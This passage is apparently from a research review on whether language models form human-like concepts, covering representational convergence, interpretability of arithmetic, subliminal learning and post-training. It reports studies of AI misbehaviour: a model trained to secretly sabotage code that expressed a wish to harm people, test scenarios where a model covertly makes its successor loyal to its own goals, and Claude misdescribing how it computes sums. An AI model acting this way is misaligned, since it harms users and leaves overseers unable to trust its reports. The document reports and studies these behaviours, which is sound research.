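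Researchers have since found several problems with this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Networks with more numbers in each activation score higher by chance. So do networks with more layers, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the pictures to measure what scores chance alone would produce.

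They applied the correction to 204 pairs of networks. For one measure of the overall arrangement, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to one another, but not on how far apart they are.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a red hatchback may have only a few other cars near it, so any network that can recognise cars will count them among its nearest neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the average agreement between vision and language networks on the ten nearest neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, a vision network might pick cars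 in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. Two vision networks still agreed well when the set grew. The agreement between pictures and text also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the set.

They concluded that vision networks and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. They compared this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as a bat's world of echoes.

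The broad categories matter most for folk concepts. People have everyday words for cars and dogs, but not for every combination of make, pose and lighting. So the criticism weakens the idea of a single shared model of reality more than the idea that different learners learn the category "dog".

Koepke and colleagues also found that the link with capability had levelled off in recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) think poor captions are part of the reason. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and similarity to a vision network was 0.46 when similarity was measured on the short, messy Wikipedia captions, and 0.66 when it was measured on careful descriptions of photographs. The correlation was still 0.59 after the careful descriptions were cut to a tenth of their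 length, so length wasn't the main reason for the difference. Skill at mathematical word problems didn't correlate significantly with similarity, which makes sense if the networks share knowledge about things that photographs show.

Agreement between the best pairs of vision and language networks was just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks that learned from the same kind of data. But these experiments also used sets of 1,024 pairs, so they don't answer the objection about coarseness. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) uses several captions for each picture and several pictures for each caption, and reports that what the two kinds of network share reflects even subtle distinctions in people's judgements.

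Two other papers agree that a lot depends on the data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, for one family of training methods, networks will learn the same representations up to a rotation if their data depict the same world and the pairs of examples they train on are related in the same way. Captions and photographs meet this condition only in part. A caption can give a person's name, which the photograph doesn't show, and leaves out nearly everything about the light. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue that no linear mapping can fully match vision and language representations, and that larger networks won't fix this because the mismatch comes from the data.

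### Convergence on what?

Even if networks do converge, researchers have reached no consensus about what they converge to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. Huh and colleagues proposed the probability distribution over events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different kinds of data have a similar structure, but objects that a distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

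*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something in a child's mind responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, does it represent dogs, sometimes mistakenly, or does it correctly represent dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk? Measures of similarity between networks can't distinguish these possibilities, because two networks could group exactly the same things together under either description. For example, a vision network and a language model might both group angry people together, even if the vision network is detecting lowered eyebrows rather than anger.

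The choice of training images could also explain the convergence. The vision networks in these experiments learned from pictures that people had taken, and people tend to photograph things they have concepts for. They take many pictures of chairs, but few of the left half of a chair and part of the wall behind it. A network trained on these pictures therefore benefits from the photographers' knowledge of chairs, even without any text. AlphaZero is better evidence in this respect, because people invented the game but didn't choose the training examples.

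### What text alone teaches

If the world supplies the concepts, a model that only reads should do worst on whatever people seldom put into words. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied models that had learned only to predict text and had had no post-training. They gave a model a definition and asked for the word, after showing it some examples of definitions with their words. With 24 examples, LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. Xu and colleagues then took the activations from just before the answer as the model's representation of the concept, and compared them with people's judgements about a large collection of everyday objects and other words:

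| Task | Word vectors (FastText) | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two words are (correlation with people) | 0.464 | 0.776 |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 43.5% | 52.4% |
| Sorting objects into categories | 77.9% | 90.6% |

People made the odd-one-out choices by looking at pictures, which the model had never seen. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the best possible score was about 68% because people disagree with one another. The model's representations also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as how fast different animals are, with a median correlation of 0.817 across 52 pairs of a category and a scale.

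The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues found the largest gaps in colour, followed by texture and shape, and point out that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour. A real distinction can still be hard to learn from text, because people rarely write that a banana is yellow.

Another team, led by Qihui Xu, reported a similar divide in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) says the models' ratings of words were close to people's on most dimensions but less close on sensory and movement-related ones. The 2025 paper's title makes the stronger claim that the models failed to recover sensorimotor features.

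So far, this favours the argument from human text, because anger and belief have no colour or texture and people write about them constantly. But Chlapanis and colleagues found a gap that does concern feelings.

### What comes to mind

When asked what comes to mind when they hear "art", people may mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis and colleagues put this kind of question to 21 language models, using instructions from two earlier studies of people. In the first experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the properties into four types: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words. The researchers then calculated how well each type's share of a model's answers for each word matched its share of people's answers.

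The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In the second experiment, the figures were about 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave too many word associations and too few feelings, and their answers were much more like one another's than like people's. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The models did much better in a third experiment, which asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related a word to emotion or to taste and smell. The best model reached 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. In two small Gemma models, Chlapanis and colleagues also found sparse autoencoder features that followed most of these scales, usually with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. When they strengthened the feature for internal states, a model listed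 more feelings.

The models therefore seem to have learned how feelings bear on abstract concepts, but they don't mention feelings unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues blame training on text and doubt that more of it will help. I'm less sure that the result is about concepts. The models included chatbots such as GPT-5.4, and post-training may have taught them to answer in the style of a reference book. Text also rarely records people's private associations; a novelist who writes about justice, for example, doesn't list the first four things that came to mind. Testing base models on the same words, with real people's lists as prompts, would show how much of the gap between models and people is due to style.

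### Is anger more like temperature or like a weed?

None of these experiments shows whether a network trained without human text would learn folk psychology. AlphaZero plays against an opponent, but it doesn't need to represent the opponent's emotions, such as anger, to play well.

Moods are plausibly natural abstractions, since tracking a mood lowers prediction error for anyone who has to predict people from their words or actions. Angry people are supposed to be impatient even about things unrelated to the offence, so several separate parts of an afternoon should each reveal the anger, as redundancy requires. But this condition often fails. A woman who is furious with her brother may be charming to her customers, and someone who saw her only at work would not know she was angry. Lasting moods and strong character traits should therefore meet the condition better than anger at a particular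 person.

Beliefs are harder still, because a single piece of behaviour usually fits many combinations of belief and desire. If Henry walks to the refrigerator, he may want his keys and believe they are there, or he may want some cheese and believe that is there. Over a longer period, the belief about the keys might still pass the test, because it would explain both where Henry looks on Monday and what he tells his wife on Tuesday, and either would be enough to reveal it. But a learner could meet the conditions with some other variable that explains the same behaviour, and the theorem would not require it to use the folk concept instead.

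For some concepts, the two explanations are hard to separate. The Gururumba men who behave like wild pigs are acting out a role that their culture describes. A network that watched them without understanding their language might well learn to recognise the condition, because it is a real pattern in their behaviour. But the pattern exists only because people have the concept. If romantic love or professional pride is partly like this, human descriptions first shape the behaviour, and learners can then find the resulting pattern without reading about it.

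Even if anger is as natural a category as temperature, that would only explain why a network represents it. A network trained on silent film of angry people would, like the weather simulator, have variables for something that happens elsewhere. To have a state that plays anger's role in its own behaviour, it would also have to act, and a chatbot acts like a person because it learned to produce what people produce. Wentworth's hypothesis therefore offers an alternative to human text as the explanation of why networks represent human concepts, but not of why they would have the states those concepts describe.

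### Separating the two explanations

An experiment could compare three networks with similar designs, each trained on a different kind of data:

- silent footage from fixed cameras in homes, shops and streets;
- ordinary writing such as emails and arguments, without any passage that ascribes a mental state to anyone;
- ordinary writing with nothing removed.

Fixed cameras are important because film-makers choose what to show, and actors portray anger according to the folk theory. The second network would learn from text that angry people wrote but not from descriptions of anger, which would separate the production route from the description route.

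Researchers could then run the test with blue and green labels on each network, using video clips for the first. If the first network sorted difficult clips, such as one of two friends wrestling on a lawn, the way people do, the concept of anger wouldn't depend on human text. If only the third network did so, it would be relying mostly on people's descriptions. If the second and third succeeded and the first failed, we could conclude that text contains traces of anger that silent behaviour doesn't, and that a network can learn from them even when nobody names them.

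A failure by the first network would be hard to interpret, because the footage might contain too little anger. Researchers would need a comparison, such as tiredness, which also changes how people move and lasts for hours. If the network learned to recognise tiredness but not anger, lack of data would be a less likely explanation. Removing references to anger from the second network's text would also be difficult, because even with "she was furious" deleted, "she hung up on him" suggests anger nearly as well.

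Simulated creatures would avoid some of these problems. A programmer could give the creatures two hidden states that control their behaviour, and write a commentary that sorts the creatures into three moods that cut across those states. One network would learn from the behaviour alone, and another from the behaviour and the commentary. If the second network kept using the three moods to predict the behaviour of new creatures, even when the two real states would predict it better, that would show that human descriptions can give a network concepts that are false of the things described.

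## What do models learn that has no human counterpart?

A model could have the folk concept of anger and still do most of its computation with states that nobody has a word for. Researchers have found several candidates, which threaten different parts of the argument from human text. A network that adds numbers by a strange method is still adding, so the method alone is little evidence of whether the network has the concept of a number. A network that recognises dogs by patterns people can't see is more of a problem, because step 5 of the argument is that a network's variables match folk concepts. Step 6 is in doubt if a model can pick up a preference from unrelated data, because folk psychology includes some idea of where preferences come from.

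### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small networks do modular addition by turning it into rotation around a circle. In modular addition, the total starts again from zero whenever it reaches a fixed number, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

On a clock face, nine o'clock is 270 degrees round from twelve, and five hours is another 150. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the hand points to two. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds numbers as lengths along a line. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry such as

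cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the network could easily confuse them. It avoids this by using several clocks whose hands move at different speeds. If a hand moves 40 places for every hour, neighbouring hours are about 127 degrees apart. An answer that looks nearly right on one clock will then look wrong on another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks used between three and eight speeds. Other researchers changed the training settings and got networks that did the same sums by different methods.

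Language models seem to do something similar with ordinary sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion weights each, using numbers from 0 to 99. They described a model's activations for a number a with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The model represents a number by its position on a line and on several circles, each of which repeats at a different interval, such as every ten numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. To add 37 and 25, the model can use the circle that repeats every ten, where 37 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, which is the position for numbers ending in 2. The line and the other circles help distinguish 62 from other numbers ending in 2.

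To test whether the model GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum, then put its activations for the first number into a run on a different sum. This raised the model's raw score for the original answer by 8.34. Putting in only the nine-quantity description raised the score by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. But for multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the score less than the statistical summary did (5.16 compared with 6.65), so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention a rival account, in which models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb.

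Nobody learns to add like this at school, but people worked out the trigonometry behind it centuries ago. The circles that repeat every two, five and ten presumably reflect people's use of base ten. A model trained on text that used base twelve might have circles that repeat every twelve.

### How Claude explains its sums

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. For a sum such as 36 + 59, some features tracked the rough size of the answer while others computed its last digit. One feature responded when the model was adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5, like an entry in an addition table.

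The same feature was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which no human reader would think of as a sum. The volumes are annual, and the year before the first one was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995, the sum of 1959 and 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the one, then add the tens. The researchers had found a different method inside the model. The mismatch makes sense given the two routes from minds to models. Claude could learn how people explain sums from the many explanations of carrying in its training text, but it had to learn to get the sums right by whatever method its network could manage.

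We normally trust people to tell us how they did a sum, but it would be a mistake to trust Claude's account. People also give false accounts of their own thinking, however. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the right, and then explained their choice by its quality. Few adults could say how they know that six and nine make fifteen. So Claude's false explanation of its arithmetic is a reason not to take a model's word for how it works, but it doesn't make the model very different from us.

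### Cats hidden in pictures of dogs

A tiny change to a photograph of a dog, too faint for anyone to notice, can make a network classify it as a cat. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that these faint patterns carry real information, though for several years many researchers had thought of the effect as a glitch. They altered photographs so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled each one with the network's mistaken answer, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from ten categories. It got 63% right, where guessing would get 10%.

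The new network could do this only because the faint patterns that make a network classify an image as a cat also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this study as an example of networks relying on concepts that people wouldn't find obvious. The network's category of cats matches ours on ordinary photographs and differs only when someone alters the picture.

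The same could be true of anger. A model might detect it partly from some pattern in punctuation or word length that no reader notices, and still agree with people about nearly every letter. But a model could use an unfamiliar clue without having an unfamiliar concept. A mother may know that her son is angry from something in his walk that she couldn't describe, and she still has the ordinary concept of anger. She would change her mind if he convinced her that his shoe hurt. If a model kept classifying a letter as angry because of its commas, however calm the rest of it was, its concept would be further from ours.

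### Owls in a list of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained another copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned owls. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

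The effect generally didn't occur when the two models had different starting weights, so the lists probably didn't contain a code for owls that any model could learn. When two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other pushes its weights towards the other's, whatever the text is about, and it can pick up other traits as a result. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small step of training.

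In folk psychology, people come to like owls by seeing them or hearing about them, not by reading someone's telephone number. Anyone who used it to predict the effect of this training would have been wrong. But the training produced an ordinary preference, at least judging by the model's answers. A head injury can also change what someone likes, and we still call the new liking a preference. Folk psychology is therefore a poor guide to how a model acquires its traits, but it could still be a good guide to how a model with those traits behaves.

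### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept the directions that were captured better by patterns from AlphaZero's own games than by patterns from human games, and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

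They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. After solving some positions and studying AlphaZero's moves, the players did better on new positions of the same kind. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) conclude that the concepts were "alien, but learnable".

Four players is a small group, and their better moves don't prove that they learned AlphaZero's concepts. The players may have picked up something more general, such as a willingness to make quiet moves where they would normally attack. Still, this is the best evidence that a network can have useful concepts that experts had missed.

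Schut's result is a problem for anyone who hopes to describe everything AlphaZero represents in the words chess players already have. But it doesn't threaten folk psychology, which has never included a complete list of the things people can think about. When a beginner learns what a pin is, she can form new beliefs, such as that the black knight can't safely move because it is pinned. She can now have beliefs about more things, but belief itself works as before.

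### Strange models and faulty tools

A network can also look strange because researchers are using the wrong tool. The method networks learn for modular multiplication seemed much messier than the one they learn for modular addition, because it involved every possible clock speed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had been analysing multiplication with mathematics suited to addition. With a different transform, the method turned out to be addition on a clock again.

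Suppose that the numbers go back to zero at seven. Every number from 1 to 6 is then a power of 3, because 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 2, 3³ = 27 leaves 6, and so on:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A network can therefore place the numbers around a circle in order of their powers of 3 (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5) and multiply by adding angles. Someone who expected the order 1, 2, 3 would see no pattern.

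Researchers still can't interpret most of what happens in a language model, and nobody knows how much of it a better tool would explain. Lindsey and colleagues described Claude 3.5 Haiku with a list of 30 million features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They assigned whatever the features missed to "error nodes", which they couldn't interpret. They got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The other prompts may have involved computations that people would find very strange, or the features may have been a poor fit for what the model was doing.

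The share of a model's autoencoder features that people, or other models, can interpret doesn't show how human the model's concepts are. That share depends on how strict the judges are, and it needs a baseline for comparison. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic procedure rated these features about as interpretable as features from trained networks. Text has patterns of its own, so a feature that responds to the word "contract" looks meaningful even if the network does nothing with it. The features that can't be interpreted don't show that a model learned alien concepts, either.

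Repeating the procedure can also give different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on activations from part of Llama 3 8B, only around 30% of the features were shared between runs. Some other designs were more stable. A feature may therefore be missing from the next run, whether nobody can name it or somebody has named it "honesty".

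Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that an autoencoder depends on theory. Using one means assuming that features are directions, so it may split a circle, such as the one that represents the days of the week, into several odd-looking fragments.

Something strange is more likely to belong to the model if it shows up without the tool. The faint patterns in photographs meet this standard because a second network learned from them, and the preference for owls meets it too. An autoencoder feature with no obvious meaning doesn't meet it until someone finds the feature by another method or shows that it has a distinctive effect on the model's behavior.

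### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the other end, with what a model could say. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in its vocabulary, they looked for a direction in its activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, either now or later in the text. If h is the activations at some layer, they calculated how much a small change in h would change the activations at the last layer, averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J, and scored each word by

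score(word) = w · Jh

where w is the vector the model normally uses to score that word at its last layer. (They also rescale Jh, which the formula leaves out.) The averaging matters because it separates words the model could say in many situations from words it happens to be about to say. They call the part of the activations made up of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25 at once, the J-space.

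In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but it had a large effect on reasoning. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then tested 90 questions that, like the one about the spider, needed an unstated intermediate step. Replacing the inside part with that of another concept changed the answer to match in 61% of cases. Replacing the much larger outside part did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also kept this change from affecting the J-space.

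Much of the model's ordinary work didn't depend on the J-space, even when the right word was active there. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic, a model that couldn't use its J-space still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

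Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 had 21, then 42, then 49 active in its J-space, in the order a person would reach them. It may still have computed each total in a strange way, such as by turning helices or looking up last digits. However, swapping number words worked less well than swapping countries, and Gurnee and colleagues allow that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space.

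The method could not have found an alien concept, because it looks only for directions that correspond to words, usually single tokens. Everything in the J-space therefore has a name. But the method did not guarantee that so much of the reasoning would depend on this small part of the model's representations. The representations outside the J-space needn't be alien either. For example, the model has to use the fact that a passage is in Spanish, or in the past tense, even when it isn't using the word for that language or tense.

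The idea of a workspace comes from a theory of consciousness, and *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses how far the comparison with Claude goes. The comparison matters for folk psychology even if Claude isn't conscious. Everyday explanations mostly cite reasons that people could give if asked, and few mention how the eyes or memory work. If a model has a part whose contents it can report and that guides its reasoning, those explanations might fit that part well and the rest of the model hardly at all.

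### Should we invent new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that existing words will mislead us even when they seem to fit. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit Alec Radford identified that responds to favourable reviews. They doubt that it represents what people mean by sentiment, and suggest calling it something like sentiment-M, with M for machine, to remind researchers to look for the differences.

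Hewitt and colleagues state as a premise that humans and machines have different concepts. AlphaZero's chess ideas support a weaker claim, that human vocabulary lacks words for some machine concepts. They don't show that a machine concept that seems to match a human one, such as sentiment or anger, will turn out to differ from it. Hewitt and colleagues expect careful inspection to reveal a difference, but this has to be checked case by case. Coining a new word such as "sentiment-M" is also risky, because people who use it may keep looking for differences from human sentiment that aren't there.

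They also consider the objection that larger models will eventually share our concepts. They reply that the gap will widen as models become better than people, and that a meaningless word in a prompt can already change a model's answer drastically. Another objection is that we could describe any new concept in existing words. They answer that long descriptions are unwieldy, as if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This is a good reason to coin words, but they are conceding that we could explain the concept without them.

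In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal on Gemma-3-4B, a small chatbot. They added a new word to its vocabulary and put the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", followed by examples of the kind of answer they wanted. Training changed only the vector for the new word. They then asked the model what the word meant, without ever having shown it a definition. For a word they had trained on wrong answers, the model described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

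A stronger model wrote these descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. To check them, the researchers put them into new requests in place of the word. In the results below, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Behaviour | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
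| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Saying "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Most of the descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, so the model could usually describe in English what it had learned as a vector. This is encouraging for efforts to translate a model's concepts. But people had chosen the seven behaviours, all of which already had short English descriptions. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether a model can learn a human concept and then describe it in English.

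In an informal trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, also gave much shorter answers. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. That may be too strong, because a person given this odd request might also guess that something should be missing. Asking people for a lack answer would test this.

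Researchers also trained a word for a concept that has no everyday name, answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than it would to a reference answer. The word worked 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they gave the model five examples instead. This is closer to the original proposal. They suggest using the same method to study traits that pass between models through data that looks meaningless to people, such as a preference for owls.

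Even if scientists need new words for models, folk concepts could survive in a more precise form, as Chalmers thinks belief and desire might. Hewitt and colleagues' proposal would count against folk psychology only if the new words grouped things so differently from the old ones that "belief" and "anger" no longer picked out anything useful.

### Is every concept within our reach?

Some machine concepts might be impossible for people to learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, according to which such concepts don't matter much. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools. The weak form is that people can understand most of those systems' important behaviour under the same conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't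 define exactly which systems the principle covers or argue that either form is true. They claim that research on the insides of networks can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true.

So far, people seem able to understand at least some of the unfamiliar things that models learn. They have worked out the clock-like methods some networks use for addition, and grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. But these cases may not be representative, because researchers publish the mechanisms they manage to understand. If a network contained a concept that humans couldn't grasp, researchers would probably see only an unexplained error or an unlabelled feature, which a bad interpretability tool can also produce.

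"Most" is also hard to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the proportion of variation explained. By that standard, the J-space is a minor part of Claude, although it had the larger effect on answers to questions that needed an intermediate step. Someone who could read only the J-space would understand under a tenth of the activations but perhaps much of the reasoning.

Even if explanatory optimism is correct, it wouldn't vindicate folk concepts. Everyday ideas about solid objects did little to help physicists understand electrons. Similarly, a complete and clear theory of language models might not use the concept of belief.

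### Brains are strange too

Defenders of folk psychology can point out that the brain also uses mechanisms nobody would have guessed. When a rat explores a room, some of its neurons fire at points that form a regular triangular grid across the floor. The everyday idea of knowing your way around gives no reason to expect this, but nobody concluded from the discovery that rats don't know where food is.

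This reply relies on a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982 and that Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks. Marr distinguished between what a system computes and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and what physical parts carry this out. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil both add, but they use different procedures and different parts. If folk psychology mostly makes claims about what a system does with its information, an odd procedure is not evidence against it.

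The reply works well for the helices and the features for last digits, since a model that rotates helices to get from 37 and 25 to 62 has still added the numbers. The reply also handles the fact that most of Claude's activations lie outside the J-space, because people can't report most of what their brains do either. It works less well for Claude's explanation that it carries the one, which misdescribes its procedure, although the stockings study shows that people make false claims of this kind too.

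The photographs are different because the strangeness is in what the network treats as a cat, which anyone can see from its answers. The training on numbers also produced a result that folk psychology would not predict, whatever the mechanism. Neither case refutes folk psychology as a whole, but its defenders can't dismiss them as details of how models work internally.

The reply could also protect concepts that should fail. If the procedure never mattered, Ned Block's lookup table would count as intelligent, and the alchemists' redefined mercury would be vindicated too. A defender still has to find states with the right causes and effects, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they changed a model's representation of a spider into that of an ant. If Claude computed its anger by rotating a helix, that would not count against folk psychology, provided that insults rotated it one way and apologies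 rotated it back. It would be harder to call the state anger if insults and apologies had no effect on it but training on a list of numbers did.

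## Does the argument hold after training that goes beyond imitation?

The argument from human text is about imitation, but the chatbots people use have also gone through post-training. Developers often train a model to behave like a character they describe in everyday psychological words, such as "honest" or "curious", which should make folk concepts fit the model better. They also use reinforcement learning, which could make folk concepts fit worse because it can reward a right answer even when the model reaches it in a way that doesn't resemble anything a person would write.

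### One character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on the earlier ideas about role-play and agent models. They describe post-training as selecting a character, which they call the Assistant, and treat each training example as evidence about what this character is like. If developers train a model to give a certain reply, the model should therefore become more like the sort of character who would give it.

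This explains some odd results. Researchers trained a model to put security holes in code without telling the user, and it began to express a desire to harm people. The same training didn't have this effect when the user asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly sabotages your program is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code at your request is only being helpful. In another case, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

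Folk psychology explains the sabotage result better than it explained the owls, since a saboteur might plausibly be malicious. But the result surprised researchers, so the explanation by character came after the fact. The effect of changing the request is stronger evidence, because the code was the same in both sets of examples.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, and in one comparison fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. However, features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much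 survives post-training.

### A character in everyday words

RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* uses the term "character training" for post-training that gives a model lasting traits, values and manners. It reports little public research on the subject as of mid-2026. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is among the most detailed public descriptions of such a character. Its 2026 revision has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). In the constitution, Anthropic says it uses words normally kept for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default after learning from so much human text. The document therefore assumes something close to steps 4 and 5 of the argument.

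Marks and colleagues think the constitution both describes Claude and helps make it what it is. Fiction has many murderous computers but few that are comfortable with being switched off, so developers have to write such a character before post-training can bring it out. Other researchers have tried this with shorter texts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used generated documents that described empathy for other creatures as something helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop, without ever telling a model to care about animals.

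Descriptions of AI can affect what a model does. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only what their training text contained about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of them "misaligned", meaning contrary to what its developers would want. For example, it could secretly make its successor loyal to its own goals. These were the results before post-training:

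| Text about AI | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% |
| Most of it removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the text. They depicted situations like those in the questions, so the models might have learned little more than the answers. But on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had generated no documents, the examples of good behaviour still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. The examples of bad behaviour did not change the rate on these questions.

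The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that strengthening a bad habit early may make it easier to find and remove in later training. Multiple-choice answers from small models show only which option each model predicts an AI assistant would choose, but that prediction largely determines a chatbot's behaviour.

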